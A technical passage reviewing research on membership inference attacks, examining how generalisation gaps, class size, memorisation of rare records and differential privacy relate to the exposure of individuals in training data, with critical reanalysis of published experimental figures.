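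The gap and the leak do not always rise together across different types of model. Shokri and colleagues trained models on the same 10,000 purchase records with Google's service and with two settings of Amazon's. Google's model had the smallest gap, 0.34, but the attack's median precision across classes was highest against it, at 0.94. Amazon's default model had a gap of 0.47 and a median precision of 0.74. The other Amazon model, which went over the data up to 100 times instead of 10, had a gap of 0.50 and a median precision of 0.84. More training increased both the gap and the leak within Amazon's service, but a customer who chose the service with the smallest gap would have picked the one that leaked most. Shokri and colleagues attribute the difference to the type and structure of the models, which neither company disclosed, so the comparison does not show which feature was responsible.

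Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring overfitting by accuracy. Once a model classifies every training record correctly, its training accuracy cannot rise, but its confidence on those records can. He and colleagues followed a network during training on CIFAR-10. The accuracy gap levelled off at about 0.3 after about 40 passes over the data, while the attack continued to improve. After 60 passes the attack was right 78% of the time, compared with the 65% expected from a gap of 0.3 alone. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the loss distributions for members and non-members had a correlation of 0.99 with the success of their best attack, against 0.88 for the accuracy gap. The higher correlation is unsurprising because the attack uses much the same information, but the results show that a model can become more exposed after its accuracy gap has stopped growing.

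A model can expose people in its training data even when the gap between its training and test performance is almost zero. Yeom and colleagues proved this using a deliberately corrupted training procedure. For each training record, the procedure adds a scrambled copy with a label computed from a secret key. An attacker who knows the key scrambles a candidate record in the same way and checks whether the model returns the secret label. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary records, so its gap hardly changes. Because somebody has to plant this leak, the proof provides little evidence about the risk when a hospital or retailer trains a model honestly.

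Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, looked for exposure without sabotage. They used Adult and MNIST, on which the 2017 attack had scarcely beaten guessing, and a small set of measurements of breast cells. All their models had gaps of about one percentage point. They did not try to find every member. They searched for records with few neighbours, as follows:

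1. They trained reference models on data available to the attacker and ran each candidate record through them.
2. They described each record by the scores these models gave it just before converting them to probabilities. Two records with similar scores counted as neighbours, even if their original features differed.
3. They kept only records for which they expected fewer than 0.1 neighbours in the target's training set.
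4. For each remaining record, they checked whether the target model's loss was lower than nearly all the losses from reference models trained without it.

The search selected 16 of 20,000 digits, 13 of 20,000 census records and 5 of 200 cell samples. The researchers then trained 100 target models for each dataset, including each selected record in the training data for half of them.

| Dataset | Records selected | Precision | Share of memberships found |
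|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 93% | 74% |
| Adult | 13 | 74% | 5% |
| Breast cells | 5 | 89% | 3% |

The result for the digits is strong, but the breast-cell result is based on only nine flagged cases, eight of them correct, and the census result is only moderately precise. On the same records, the 2017 attack never reached 70% precision. Regularisation reduced the exposure but did not eliminate it. With a looser selection rule, the search found 52 exposed digits in the ordinary models and one after a light L2 penalty. The attack still detected that digit in 55% of the models trained on it, with no false alarms. For one census record, querying the record itself with a strict threshold revealed nothing. Combining the model's answers on 15 other, artificially constructed records revealed its membership in 14% of the models trained on it, again with no false alarms.

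The gap can be small even when some digits are exposed, because so few records are involved. Each MNIST training set held 10,000 digits, including about eight of the selected 16. Even if the model classified all eight correctly after training on them and would have misclassified every one otherwise, they would add only 0.0008 to the gap. A record can also be exposed without adding to the gap. If models trained on a patient's record give the correct procedure a confidence of 0.95 and models trained without it give 0.6, they all classify the patient correctly, but the difference in confidence may still reveal that the record was in the training set.

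Khalil and colleagues likewise found that the exposed photographs in their best CIFAR-10 model were mostly unusual for their class, such as a cat partly hidden behind a red net. They describe the model as not overfitted, but it classified 99.9% of its training photographs correctly and 91.8% of new ones. That eight-point gap is much larger than those in Long and colleagues' experiments, and by the theorem it would be enough to cause leakage by itself. Their results are therefore better evidence about which records are exposed than about whether exposure can occur without overfitting. Since the classes in CIFAR-10 are the same size, the results also show that a record can be exposed because it is unusual, even when its class is no smaller than the others.

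Preen and Smith (2026) ran the most recent test of the gap as a warning sign, in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*. They trained 44 networks of various sizes on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a table of numerical records in ten classes, and attacked each with the likelihood-ratio test. Models with larger gaps tended to have higher AUCs, with rank correlations of 0.67 for CIFAR-10 and 0.54 for Volkert. But the correlation between the gap and the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and −0.34 for Volkert. The gap was therefore a rough guide to these models' average exposure, but not a reliable guide to the exposure of the members whom an attacker could identify most confidently. All the models were of one simple type, so the exact correlations may not hold for others.

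A generalisation gap is therefore sufficient for some exposure, because by the formula any gap gives a working attack. He and colleagues state that overfitting is not sufficient for membership inference to succeed, but their measurements show only that the gap does not determine how well a strong attack performs. A large gap is not necessary for exposure either, since the exposed digits came from models with almost no gap.

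Whether exposure requires overfitting in a wider sense depends on how overfitting is defined. An attacker can expose a record only if it detectably changed the model's answers. If every such change counts as overfitting, exposure always involves overfitting by definition. But overfitting usually means fitting patterns that do not hold in the population, and exposure does not require that. Long and colleagues point out that some of their exposed digits, such as eights written at unusual angles, probably helped the model read similar digits it had not seen. A hospital could therefore eliminate the accidental patterns in its model of a rare operation and still expose the patients from whom the model learned the real ones.

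## How a record's exposure falls as its class gains examples

A record changes a model less when the training set holds many similar ones, so its exposure falls as its class grows. Tobaben and colleagues derived the rate of this fall for a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly, then tested it on image models. In the simple classifier, the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is roughly proportional to 1/√S, where S is the number of examples per class. Halving the advantage therefore takes about four times as many examples per class, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many.

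### The square-root law in a simple classifier

In this classifier, a record x is a long list of numbers, and the records of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre, m. Training averages the S training records of each class. To classify a new record, the model computes its similarity to each class average and picks the class with the highest similarity. The similarity of two lists, written x·m for x and m, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The attacker sees a record's similarity to the average of its own class and has to decide whether the record was included in that average.

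The derivation compares training sets that contain x with training sets in which another member of the class takes its place.

1. The record makes up 1/S of the class average. Replacing it with another member, which on average equals m, moves the class average by (x − m)/S. The expected score therefore changes by x·(x − m)/S.
2. The score also varies because the attacker does not know which other records the developer used. If v is the variance of x's similarity to a random member of its class, the score has a variance of about v/S and a standard deviation of √(v/S).
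3. The attacker's chances depend on the change in step 1 divided by the standard deviation in step 2. This ratio is r = K/√S, where K = |x·(x − m)|/√v.
4. The likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible test here, has a true-positive rate of Φ(z + r). Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, and z is the point at which Φ(z) equals the chosen false-positive rate.
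5. When r is small, the advantage is approximately φ(z) × K/√S, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

The record's own effect shrinks as 1/S, but the random variation that hides it shrinks as 1/√S, so the attacker's advantage falls only as 1/√S. The factor φ(z) depends on the false-positive rate the attacker accepts. It is 0.175 at a rate of 10% and 0.0034 at 0.1%. The number of classes does not appear in the result.

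K is the part that depends on the record. Its numerator generally grows with the record's distance from the centre of its class, and its denominator grows as the other members vary more in ways that affect the record's score. K is therefore high for a record that is far from the centre in a direction in which the rest of its class hardly varies, such as a 30-year-old cataract patient in a class where nearly all the patients are elderly.

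Suppose a typical record has K = 2 and an unusual one K = 8. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the exact formula in step 4 gives these chances of detecting each record when it is in the training set:

| Examples in the class | Typical record detected | Advantage (points) | Unusual record detected | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0% | 4.0 | 31.5% | 21.5 |
| 400 | 11.9% | 1.9 | 18.9% | 8.9 |
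| 1,600 | 10.9% | 0.9 | 14.0% | 4.0 |

The unusual record needs 1,600 examples in its class to be as safe as the typical record is with 100, because its K is four times as large and the number of examples needed grows with the square of K.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, analysed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They found that leaving a record out of training raises the expected loss on it by about 2ε²h/(n − p), where n is the number of records, p is the number of features, h is the record's squared distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction, and ε is how far the record's outcome departs from the true general pattern. This increase falls as 1/n, faster than the square-root law, but it measures only the record's average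 effect. By the same formulas, the random variation in the model's error on the record falls as 1/√n. The ratio of the average effect to this variation is what matters to an attacker, and it again falls as 1/√n.

Their result also implies that even a record far from the centre is barely exposed if ε is near zero. A patient with unusual features adds little to the model if the general pattern already predicts the outcome.

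Some evidence from real networks suggests that distance matters. Khalil and colleagues plotted a network's internal representation of its training photographs and found the most exposed photographs mainly at the edges of their class clusters. This is only weak support for the distance term, because the plot compressed many dimensions into two, which can distort distances.

### Tests on fine-tuned image models

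Fine-tuning adjusts a network already trained on a large general dataset by training it on a smaller, possibly sensitive one. In their main experiments, Tobaben and colleagues trained only a new last layer. That layer holds one list of weights per class and scores an image by its similarity to each list, much as the simple classifier compares images with its averages.

*Understanding Practical Membership Privacy of Deep Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, reported that exposure fell as a power of S. The later experiments used six image collections with between 2 and 100 classes and between 8 and 65,536 examples per class. The researchers attacked each model with the likelihood-ratio test, using 256 reference models, and repeated the experiment six times. Every class in a training set had the same number of examples, so the results do not show how exposed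 a small class's records are when other classes are larger.

The widest range of S came from Patch Camelyon, a collection of pathology images in two classes. The last column starts at the first measured value and halves at each step, as the square-root law predicts.

| Examples per class | Members found at a 10% false-positive rate | Advantage (points) | Predicted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26.6% | 16.6 | 16.6 |
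| 1,024 | 19.1% | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 4,096 | 14.4% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 16,384 | 11.8% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 65,536 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The law fits well up to 16,384 examples. After that the advantage falls faster than predicted, though by then it is so small that rounding matters.

Tobaben and colleagues fitted one equation to all six collections:

log(advantage) = a × log S + b × log C + constant,

where C is the number of classes. The law predicts a = −0.5 and b = 0.

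| False-positive rate | a (examples per class) | b (number of classes) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.506 | 0.090 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | −0.555 | 0.182 | 0.946 |
| 0.001 | −0.627 | 0.300 | 0.930 |

R² is the share of the variation in log(advantage) that the equation accounts for. When the researchers applied the equation to a different pre-trained network without refitting it, it still accounted for 79% of the variation at a false-positive rate of 0.001.

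The steeper slopes at low false-positive rates can be consistent with the theory. The square root comes from the approximation in step 5, which is accurate only for smaller r when the false-positive rate is low. For the unusual record above, going from 100 to 400 examples cuts the advantage by a factor of 2.4 at a false-positive rate of 0.1 and by a factor of 3.9 at 0.001.

For Patch Camelyon, the researchers also measured the exposure of each image separately. They trained 257 models and attacked each in turn, using the other 256 as reference models. These are the advantages at a false-positive rate of 0.1:

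| Image | 16,384 examples per class | 65,536 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 99th percentile | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 95th percentile | 0.11 | 0.07 |

(The published table calls these figures true-positive rates, but some are below 0.1 and they match the published slopes only if they are advantages.)

Across all the set sizes tested, the slopes at these percentiles were between −0.48 and −0.57, close to the predicted value. The slope for the most exposed image was only −0.27, so halving the advantage takes about 13 times as many examples.

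Two features of the measurement probably flatten that slope. First, the advantage cannot exceed 0.9 at a false-positive rate of 0.1, so an image that the attacker detects almost every time has to become much less distinctive before its advantage drops noticeably. The slope was steeper, at −0.35, in the largest sets. Second, the most exposed image may differ from one size to the next. The law describes a given record as its class grows, whereas a larger set is more likely to include an extreme image.

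### How many examples would be enough

Tobaben and colleagues calculated how many examples per class a two-class model would need for the predicted true-positive rate to fall to the limit set by differential privacy. With ε = 1, that limit is about 27% at a false-positive rate of 10%. They repeated the calculation for stricter values of ε.

| ε | Average, rate 0.1 | Average, rate 0.01 | Average, rate 0.001 | Most exposed record, rate 0.1 |
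|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

Someone who checked only average exposure at a lenient false-positive rate might therefore think a class of 160 examples is safe. For 100 classes, as in the hospital data, the same equation gives about 310, 9,700 and 120,000 examples per class at ε = 1. The hospital training set averaged 100 examples per class.

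These numbers describe how one attack performs at one false-positive rate, so none of them provides the guarantee that differential privacy does. Tobaben and colleagues add that a model actually trained with differential privacy at these values of ε would be far less exposed than the limit allows.

The figure of 7 million is also an extrapolation to more than a hundred times the largest class tested. If the advantage against the most exposed image continued to fall from 0.49 at the steeper slope of −0.35, about 1.3 million examples would be enough. Both figures are far more examples than a hospital could collect for a rare operation.

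The usual way of running these tests may overstate exposure. To save computation, researchers draw all the training sets from one fixed pool, typically taking half of it each time, as Tobaben and colleagues did. These sets overlap, so the models vary less than they would if each were trained on a fresh sample from the population. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that this makes the attacker's bell curves too narrow and the records too easy to tell apart. Using half the pool can halve the variance, which inflates r by up to 41%. Under the square-root law, the average number of examples needed could be as little as half the published figure. The slope should change less, because the fraction drawn was the same at every class size.

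Jälkö and colleagues also found that an overall false-positive rate of 0.001 can combine a much higher rate for some records with a lower one for others, because researchers often apply one threshold to the scores of all records. This makes the table's figures at that rate harder to interpret than they appear.

### More classes or smaller classes

The attack on the purchase models grew more precise as the number of shopping styles rose. But each model was trained on 10,000 records, so going from 2 styles to 100 also cut the average number of records per style, S, from 5,000 to 100.

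Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, faced the same difficulty with decision trees, which classify a record through a series of questions about its features. Their attack was right 82% of the time with 10 shopping styles and 96% with 100. The spread of records within a style hardly changed, so they attributed the rise to the larger number of classes and the harder task. They argue that with more classes, each occupies a smaller region, and a single record is more likely to shift a boundary. But they too sampled 10,000 records each time, so the average number per style fell from 1,000 to 100.

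In the photograph experiments by Shokri and colleagues, the attack's median precision was 0.98 with 199 photographs in each of 100 classes and 0.78 with 250 in each of ten classes. Class size alone does not explain the difference, because precision was still 0.97 with 295 photographs in each of the 100 classes. However, the two collections contain different pictures, and the task with 100 classes was much harder. Even with their largest training sets, the models classified only 20% of new photographs correctly, compared with 60% for ten classes.

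Tobaben and colleagues removed most of this difficulty by choosing classes at random from a single collection and keeping S at 32. In CIFAR-100, going from 2 classes to 64 raised the share of members found from 33% to 61% at a false-positive rate of 10%, and from 3.5% to 21% at a rate of 0.1%. Exposure rose even though the training set grew from 64 photographs to 2,048. The number of classes therefore affects exposure itself, unlike in the simple classifier, which averages each class separately. The trend was uneven, though. In a collection of aerial photographs, the attack found 15% of members with 8 classes and 11% with 16, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

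In the purchase experiments, cutting S from 5,000 to 100 appears to have mattered more than raising the number of classes from 2 to 100, though the fitted equation gives only a rough comparison. At a false-positive rate of 0.1, the first change multiplies the predicted advantage by 7.2 and the second by 1.4. At a rate of 0.001, the factors are 11.6 and 3.2.

These figures probably understate the effect of class count, because the equation was fitted to six collections that also differ in other ways. Within CIFAR-100, the 32-fold increase in classes multiplied the advantage by 2.2 at the lenient rate and 6.2 at the strict one. Under the fitted equation, a 32-fold cut in S would multiply it by 5.8 and 8.8 respectively. If shopping records behave like these images, smaller classes explain some but not all of the rise, and more of it than the number of classes does.

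### Where the law may fail

Unlike the tested image models, the hospital and purchase models were trained from scratch, which probably makes them more exposed. For a CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 photographs per class, the fitted equation predicts that an attacker will find about 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues, who trained such models from scratch, measured 8.4%. For CIFAR-100 with 250 photographs per class, the equation predicts about 8%, while the measured figure is about 28%.

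Tobaben and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A network trained from scratch learns all its parameters from the sensitive records, whereas fine-tuning adjusts only some of them. Carlini and colleagues also used a stronger version of the attack, which queries the model with altered copies of each photograph. The size of the gap does not show how much each reason contributes to it.

Exposure might also fall at a different rate in models trained from scratch. The law requires r to approach zero as S grows, and Tobaben and colleagues warn that this may not happen in large networks trained from scratch. Such a network might keep fitting a record individually however many other examples its class has. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Shokri and colleagues, six times as many photographs per class lowered the attack's median precision only from 0.78 to 0.71. This does not refute the law,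 because precision is a different measure from the advantage at a fixed false-positive rate, but it shows that more data sometimes helps only a little.

The data may also matter. The derivation assumes that records follow a bell-shaped distribution around their class centre, so extreme records are very rare. Hospital stays, coded as thousands of yes-or-no features, may not follow that pattern. The experiments also used only image collections that the models could classify with more than 80% accuracy, while Google's hospital model reached 52%.

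The protection a large class offers depends on how much the attacker knows. In the simple classifier, the record's effect on the score is hard to detect only because the attacker is uncertain about the other training records. An attacker who knew all of them could calculate the score with and without the remaining record and see which score the model returned, however large the class was.

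## Memorising rare cases: a fault of training or a condition of accuracy

A developer could protect a 30-year-old cataract patient by training the model so that it never depends strongly on any one record. If the model still classified new patients as well as before, memorising that patient's record was a fault of training. If it did worse on other young cataract patients, the developer would have to weigh the model's accuracy for them against the first patient's privacy.

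### Memorisation with and without a record

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of a label by a comparison. Train many models on the full training set and note how often they give a record its recorded label. Then remove the record, train many more models, and note how often they give that label. The memorisation score is the difference:

score = P(correct, trained with the record) − P(correct, trained without it).

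If models trained with the young patient's record predict the right procedure 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 15% of the time, the score is 0.8.

The memorisation score, averaged over all training records and over random draws of the training set, equals the generalisation gap, apart from a negligible difference due to training on one record fewer. A large gap therefore means that the model has memorised many labels. A small gap limits only the average score. With a gap of one percentage point, a model could have memorised 100 of 10,000 hospital stays completely and the rest not at all.

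Memorisation also differs from overfitting to accidental patterns, because what a model learns from a single patient may be true of the next.

The score equals the advantage of an attacker who knows all the other training records and applies the simple rule of Yeom and colleagues to the remaining one, calling it a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, proved a lower bound of this kind for an attacker with that much knowledge. In their experiments on images, fewer than 20 reference models were enough to find every highly memorised member at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while randomly chosen records often needed more than 200. They also report that many records from under-represented groups were not especially exposed, so belonging to such a group is a poor substitute for the score. A record with a score of zero can still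 be exposed, because the score ignores changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same.

### Why accuracy might require memorisation

Feldman argues that for some kinds of data, no learner can come close to the best possible accuracy without memorising. The argument has four premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of distinct subpopulations, such as cataract operations on the elderly, on diabetics and on the young. Many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of all records.
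2. A learner cannot reliably classify the records of a subpopulation until it has seen an example.
3. What the learner picks up from one example carries over to the rest of that subpopulation.
4. The learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is. From a single example, it cannot tell whether more such records will follow or whether this one was a freak.

Call a record a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation in the training set. By the third premise, fitting a singleton helps with future records of the same kind, and by the second, fitting it means memorising it. The fourth premise prevents the learner from memorising only the singletons that will turn out to be useful. Feldman's theorem puts a price on leaving them out:

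excess error ≥ τ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong,

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set.

This example scales one of Feldman's to a training set of 10,000 hospital stays with two possible labels. Half of all stays come from 5,000 subpopulations that each supply one stay in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million subpopulations that each supply one stay in 100 million. The training set will contain about 1,840 singletons (stays that are the only one from their subpopulation) from the first half and about 5,000 from the second. The subpopulations behind the 1,840 will supply 18.4% of future stays, so a model that guessed their labels would lose 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. The subpopulations behind the other 5,000 will supply only 0.005%. A developer who could tell the two kinds of singleton apart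 would fit only the first. A developer who cannot must fit both or give up the accuracy, and fitting both exposes about 5,000 patients whose records add almost nothing to it.

The effect is smaller but still large for a more realistic distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is one-half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, about 17% of records are singletons. Feldman calculates that, with ten equally common classes, a model that fails to fit these singletons has an error rate about seven points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

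The argument also covers some wrong labels. Fitting a singleton's recorded label is the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, though the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain. A mislabelled routine operation among 400 similar ones is different, because the other records indicate the correct label and memorising the error may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

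Whether a model must memorise rare cases to be accurate depends on how much of the population belongs to subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training records. Feldman proves that if almost none of it does, ignoring the singletons barely reduces accuracy, however many singletons there are. So the theory alone cannot establish that a hospital's model has to memorise patients. For a model trained on 10,000 stays, that depends on how many kinds of patient turn up about once in 10,000 stays. Collecting more data does not necessarily end the problem, since with 100,000 stays the kinds that matter are those that turn up about once in 100,000.

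### The evidence from photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image datasets. Exact memorisation scores would have required millions of training runs, so they estimated the scores by training 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training set. For each image, they compared the networks trained with and without it.

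About 32% of the ImageNet photographs had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference of 0.8 points suggests that memorised photographs were more useful than average, which is modest support for the theory.

If the theory is right, some memorised training photographs should each help the model with one or two similar new ones. In a second, more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which the training photograph had a score of at least 0.25 and its presence raised accuracy on the new photograph by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test photographs. For 774 of the 888, only one training photograph had an effect that large. When they removed the training photographs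 in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

Some of those pairs are artefacts. Where the effect exceeded 40 percentage points, the two photographs were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series. A hospital dataset would produce the same artefact if one of a patient's stays were in the training set and another in the test set. But more than 80% of the effects were below 40 points, and most of those pairs were merely similar pictures.

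Another possible objection is that removing a photograph from the training set measures the value of having it, which may differ from the value of memorising it. This objection is weaker for a photograph that is the only one of its kind in the set, because it is hard to see how a model could use it to recognise similar photographs without also getting better at recognising it.

Earlier experiments by Arpit and colleagues seemed to count against the theory more directly. They found that some forms of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly less accurate on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks had still memorised a great deal, since they fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but classified at most 78% of new images correctly. The two techniques that did reduce the fit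 to real labels, to about 97%, were also the ones that lowered accuracy on new images as they lowered the ability to fit random labels.

Pretraining is a more serious challenge because it undermines the second premise. A network that has already learned from a large general collection may recognise a rare subpopulation before it is trained on any sensitive examples, so it would not need to memorise them. Feldman and Zhang kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its last layer on random subsets of CIFAR-100. The number of photographs with memorisation scores of at least 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. But the fixed layers had been trained on all the photographs, including those left out of the subsets, so they already contained what the network had memorised. The result locates memorisation in the earlier layers and does not show that pretraining on other people's data would remove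 it.

### Removing the most exposed records

If only a few records are badly exposed, a developer might delete them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training photographs and ranked the photographs by how often the likelihood-ratio test classified their membership correctly. They deleted the 5,000 most exposed, trained new networks on the rest and repeated the test.

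| Photographs under attack | Members found at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed, before the deletion | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the deletion and retraining | 0.6% |

Deletion thus made the remaining photographs about six times as easy to find. The researchers ruled out several explanations. Rankings from two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed almost perfectly, so noise was not the cause. Deleting 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 least exposed, had almost no effect, so the smaller training set was not the cause. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicates. Freed capacity for memorising other photographs did not explain it either, because the effect persisted when they filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100.

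The favoured explanation is that ordinary records become unusual once the more extreme ones are gone. Suppose a training set contains two young cataract patients, aged 30 and 36. Each partly protects the other, since a model trained without one can still learn from the other. If the 30-year-old's record is the more exposed and the hospital deletes it, the 36-year-old becomes the only young patient in the class. A patient who withdraws from a dataset can therefore raise someone else's exposure, and an audit that found the 36-year-old safe is out of date once the 30-year-old has left.

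### Experiments with unequal classes

The theory suggests that small classes should contain many records without close neighbours. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019) first examined this in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* with a decision tree trained on the Adult census records, in which fewer than a quarter of people earn more than $50,000. As the tree grew deeper and overfit more, these high earners became more exposed than the dataset as a whole. The class sizes stayed the same throughout, so the same increase in overfitting exposed the smaller class more.

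One experiment varied the share of automobile photographs in a CIFAR-10 training set. At 10%, the same share as every other class, these photographs were less exposed than average. At 5% or less, they were more exposed than average, and the difference widened as the share fell to 1%. Because the subject of the photographs did not change, this is good evidence that class size itself affects exposure.

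Their results for photographs of faces are more striking but harder to interpret. The attack was right about 90% of the time for people from racial minorities and 63% for white people. It was right 77% of the time for women, who made up less than a quarter of the training data, and 68% for men. But the model's task was to predict race and gender, so people in a minority were also in a smaller class. The experiment therefore does not establish that a small group is more exposed when its members are spread over large classes.

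Truex and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds noise. When automobiles made up 2% of the data, private training reduced the model's performance on them more than it reduced overall accuracy, even at ε = 1,000, where the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless. Feldman's theory predicts this pattern, since limiting memorisation should reduce performance most where the model has the fewest examples.

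Hu and colleagues measured every class in their unequal versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the likelihood-ratio test with 63 reference models and averaged the results over ten target models.

| Training set | Class | Training records | Accuracy on new photographs | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, factor 100 | Largest | 2,500 | 89.6% | 0.5% |
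| | Smallest | 25 | 35.0% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, factor 500 | Largest | 2,500 | 92.6% | 1.0% |
| | Smallest | 5 | 3.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, factor 50 | Largest | 250 | 88.5% | 6.3% |
| | Smallest | 5 | 2.9% | 98.0% |

In a balanced CIFAR-10 set of similar total size, the attack found about 16% of members in every class. Imbalance therefore made the largest class safer and the smallest more exposed. The share of members found in the largest class fell from 17% to 1% as the class grew about fivefold, a much steeper fall than the square-root law predicts.

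The result for the smallest class at a factor of 500 is hard to reconcile with the argument that exposing such a class is necessary for accuracy. The networks responded very differently to the five training photographs than to new ones, yet they classified only 3.5% of new photographs from that class correctly. Whatever they memorised hardly carried over to new photographs, contrary to Feldman's third premise, so the people in such a class would have been exposed with almost no gain in accuracy.

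Small classes were also more exposed in a collection of newsgroup posts with 600 documents in its largest class and about 12 in its smallest. When the attacker did not know the true class proportions and trained the reference models on classes of equal size, the attack became much weaker against large classes but only slightly weaker against small ones. Hu and colleagues also estimated how much each photograph contributed to correct classification. In the small classes, photographs that contributed more tended to be more exposed, but this link was weak when the classes were equal in size.

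Next they tried to improve accuracy on small classes without increasing exposure. Six alternative loss functions, most of which make errors on small classes count for more or demand a wider margin there, did little for privacy. One of them raised accuracy on the smallest class from about 3% to 43%, but the attack still found nearly all its members. Pretraining helped accuracy far more. These are the results for a factor of 500:

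| Training | Accuracy, smallest class | Members found, smallest class | Members found, largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Over 90% | 80% | About 0.1% |
| From scratch, private, ε = 2.79 | 0% | 12.62% | 0.13% |
| Pretrained, private, ε = 2.95 | 93% | 25% | 0.17% |

(The 80% is the headline figure for fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tried six methods, and the least exposed of them still left 54% of members identifiable.)

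The second row is directly relevant to whether accuracy requires memorisation. The researchers set the fine-tuned classifier's initial weights using CLIP, a model that has learned to match images with words, so the classifier could probably recognise most photographs in the smallest class before training on any of the five. If so, the label of a typical member had a low memorisation score, yet the attack found more than half of the members. Exposure of that kind comes from differences in confidence, and Feldman's argument gives no reason to think that accuracy requires it. Hu and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a model fine-tuned without the five photographs, which would have settled the point. A hospital may also have no equivalent of CLIP for its coded records of a rare operation.

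Private training from scratch kept accuracy above 90% for the largest class but reduced it to about zero for most of the others. Weakening the privacy guarantee to an ε of about 10, and then to about 10 million, restored accuracy for the larger classes and increased the exposure of the smaller ones.

### A result above the theoretical limit

The figure of 12.62% is higher than the privacy guarantee should allow. With ε = 2.79, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most e^2.79 × 0.1%, or about 1.6%, of members. For the pretrained private model, the limit is 1.9% and the reported figure is 25%. These limits apply to every record, and so to the average over any class, provided the false-positive rate within that class really is 0.1%.

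Hu and colleagues do not state whether they set one threshold for all records or a separate one for each class. With a single threshold, the smallest class could have had a much higher false-positive rate than the dataset as a whole, because it contains only about one in a thousand of the non-members. A false-positive rate of 0.8% within the class would be enough to make 12.62% possible.

Their other results suggest a separate threshold for each class. At a factor of 100, the smallest class has 25 members and, since the researchers used equal numbers of each, about 25 non-members, so one false alarm is a false-positive rate of 4%. The share of members found in this class was 45% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 30% at rates from 2% down to 0.1%. A separate threshold would produce this pattern, because a 5% rate allows one false alarm and the stricter rates allow none. Hu and colleagues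 interpret the levelling-off as a distinct privacy risk of small classes, but the small number of non-members explains it.

At a factor of 500, the smallest class has about five non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% can only mean that the test flagged none of them. The reported figure is then the share of members that scored higher than all five. Random guessing would achieve this for one member in six, or 16.7%, because the member and the five non-members are equally likely to score highest. The 12.62% is below that, and although the 25% is above it, random guessing over ten target models would reach 25% roughly one time in ten. So neither figure is evidence that private training broke its guarantee, or that it protects small classes less than large ones.

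Chance does not explain the 100% for ordinary training. A test that ranked records at random would place all five members above all five non-members once in 252 attempts, but the attack did so for all ten models. However, seeing no false alarms in about 50 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 6%, so the experiment cannot measure how the attack performs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The comparison with the largest class, where 0.1% corresponds to two or three false alarms, exaggerates the difference by an unknown amount. The results for small classes are also erratic, since the attack found 61% of members when the smallest class had 50 records and 30% when it had 25.

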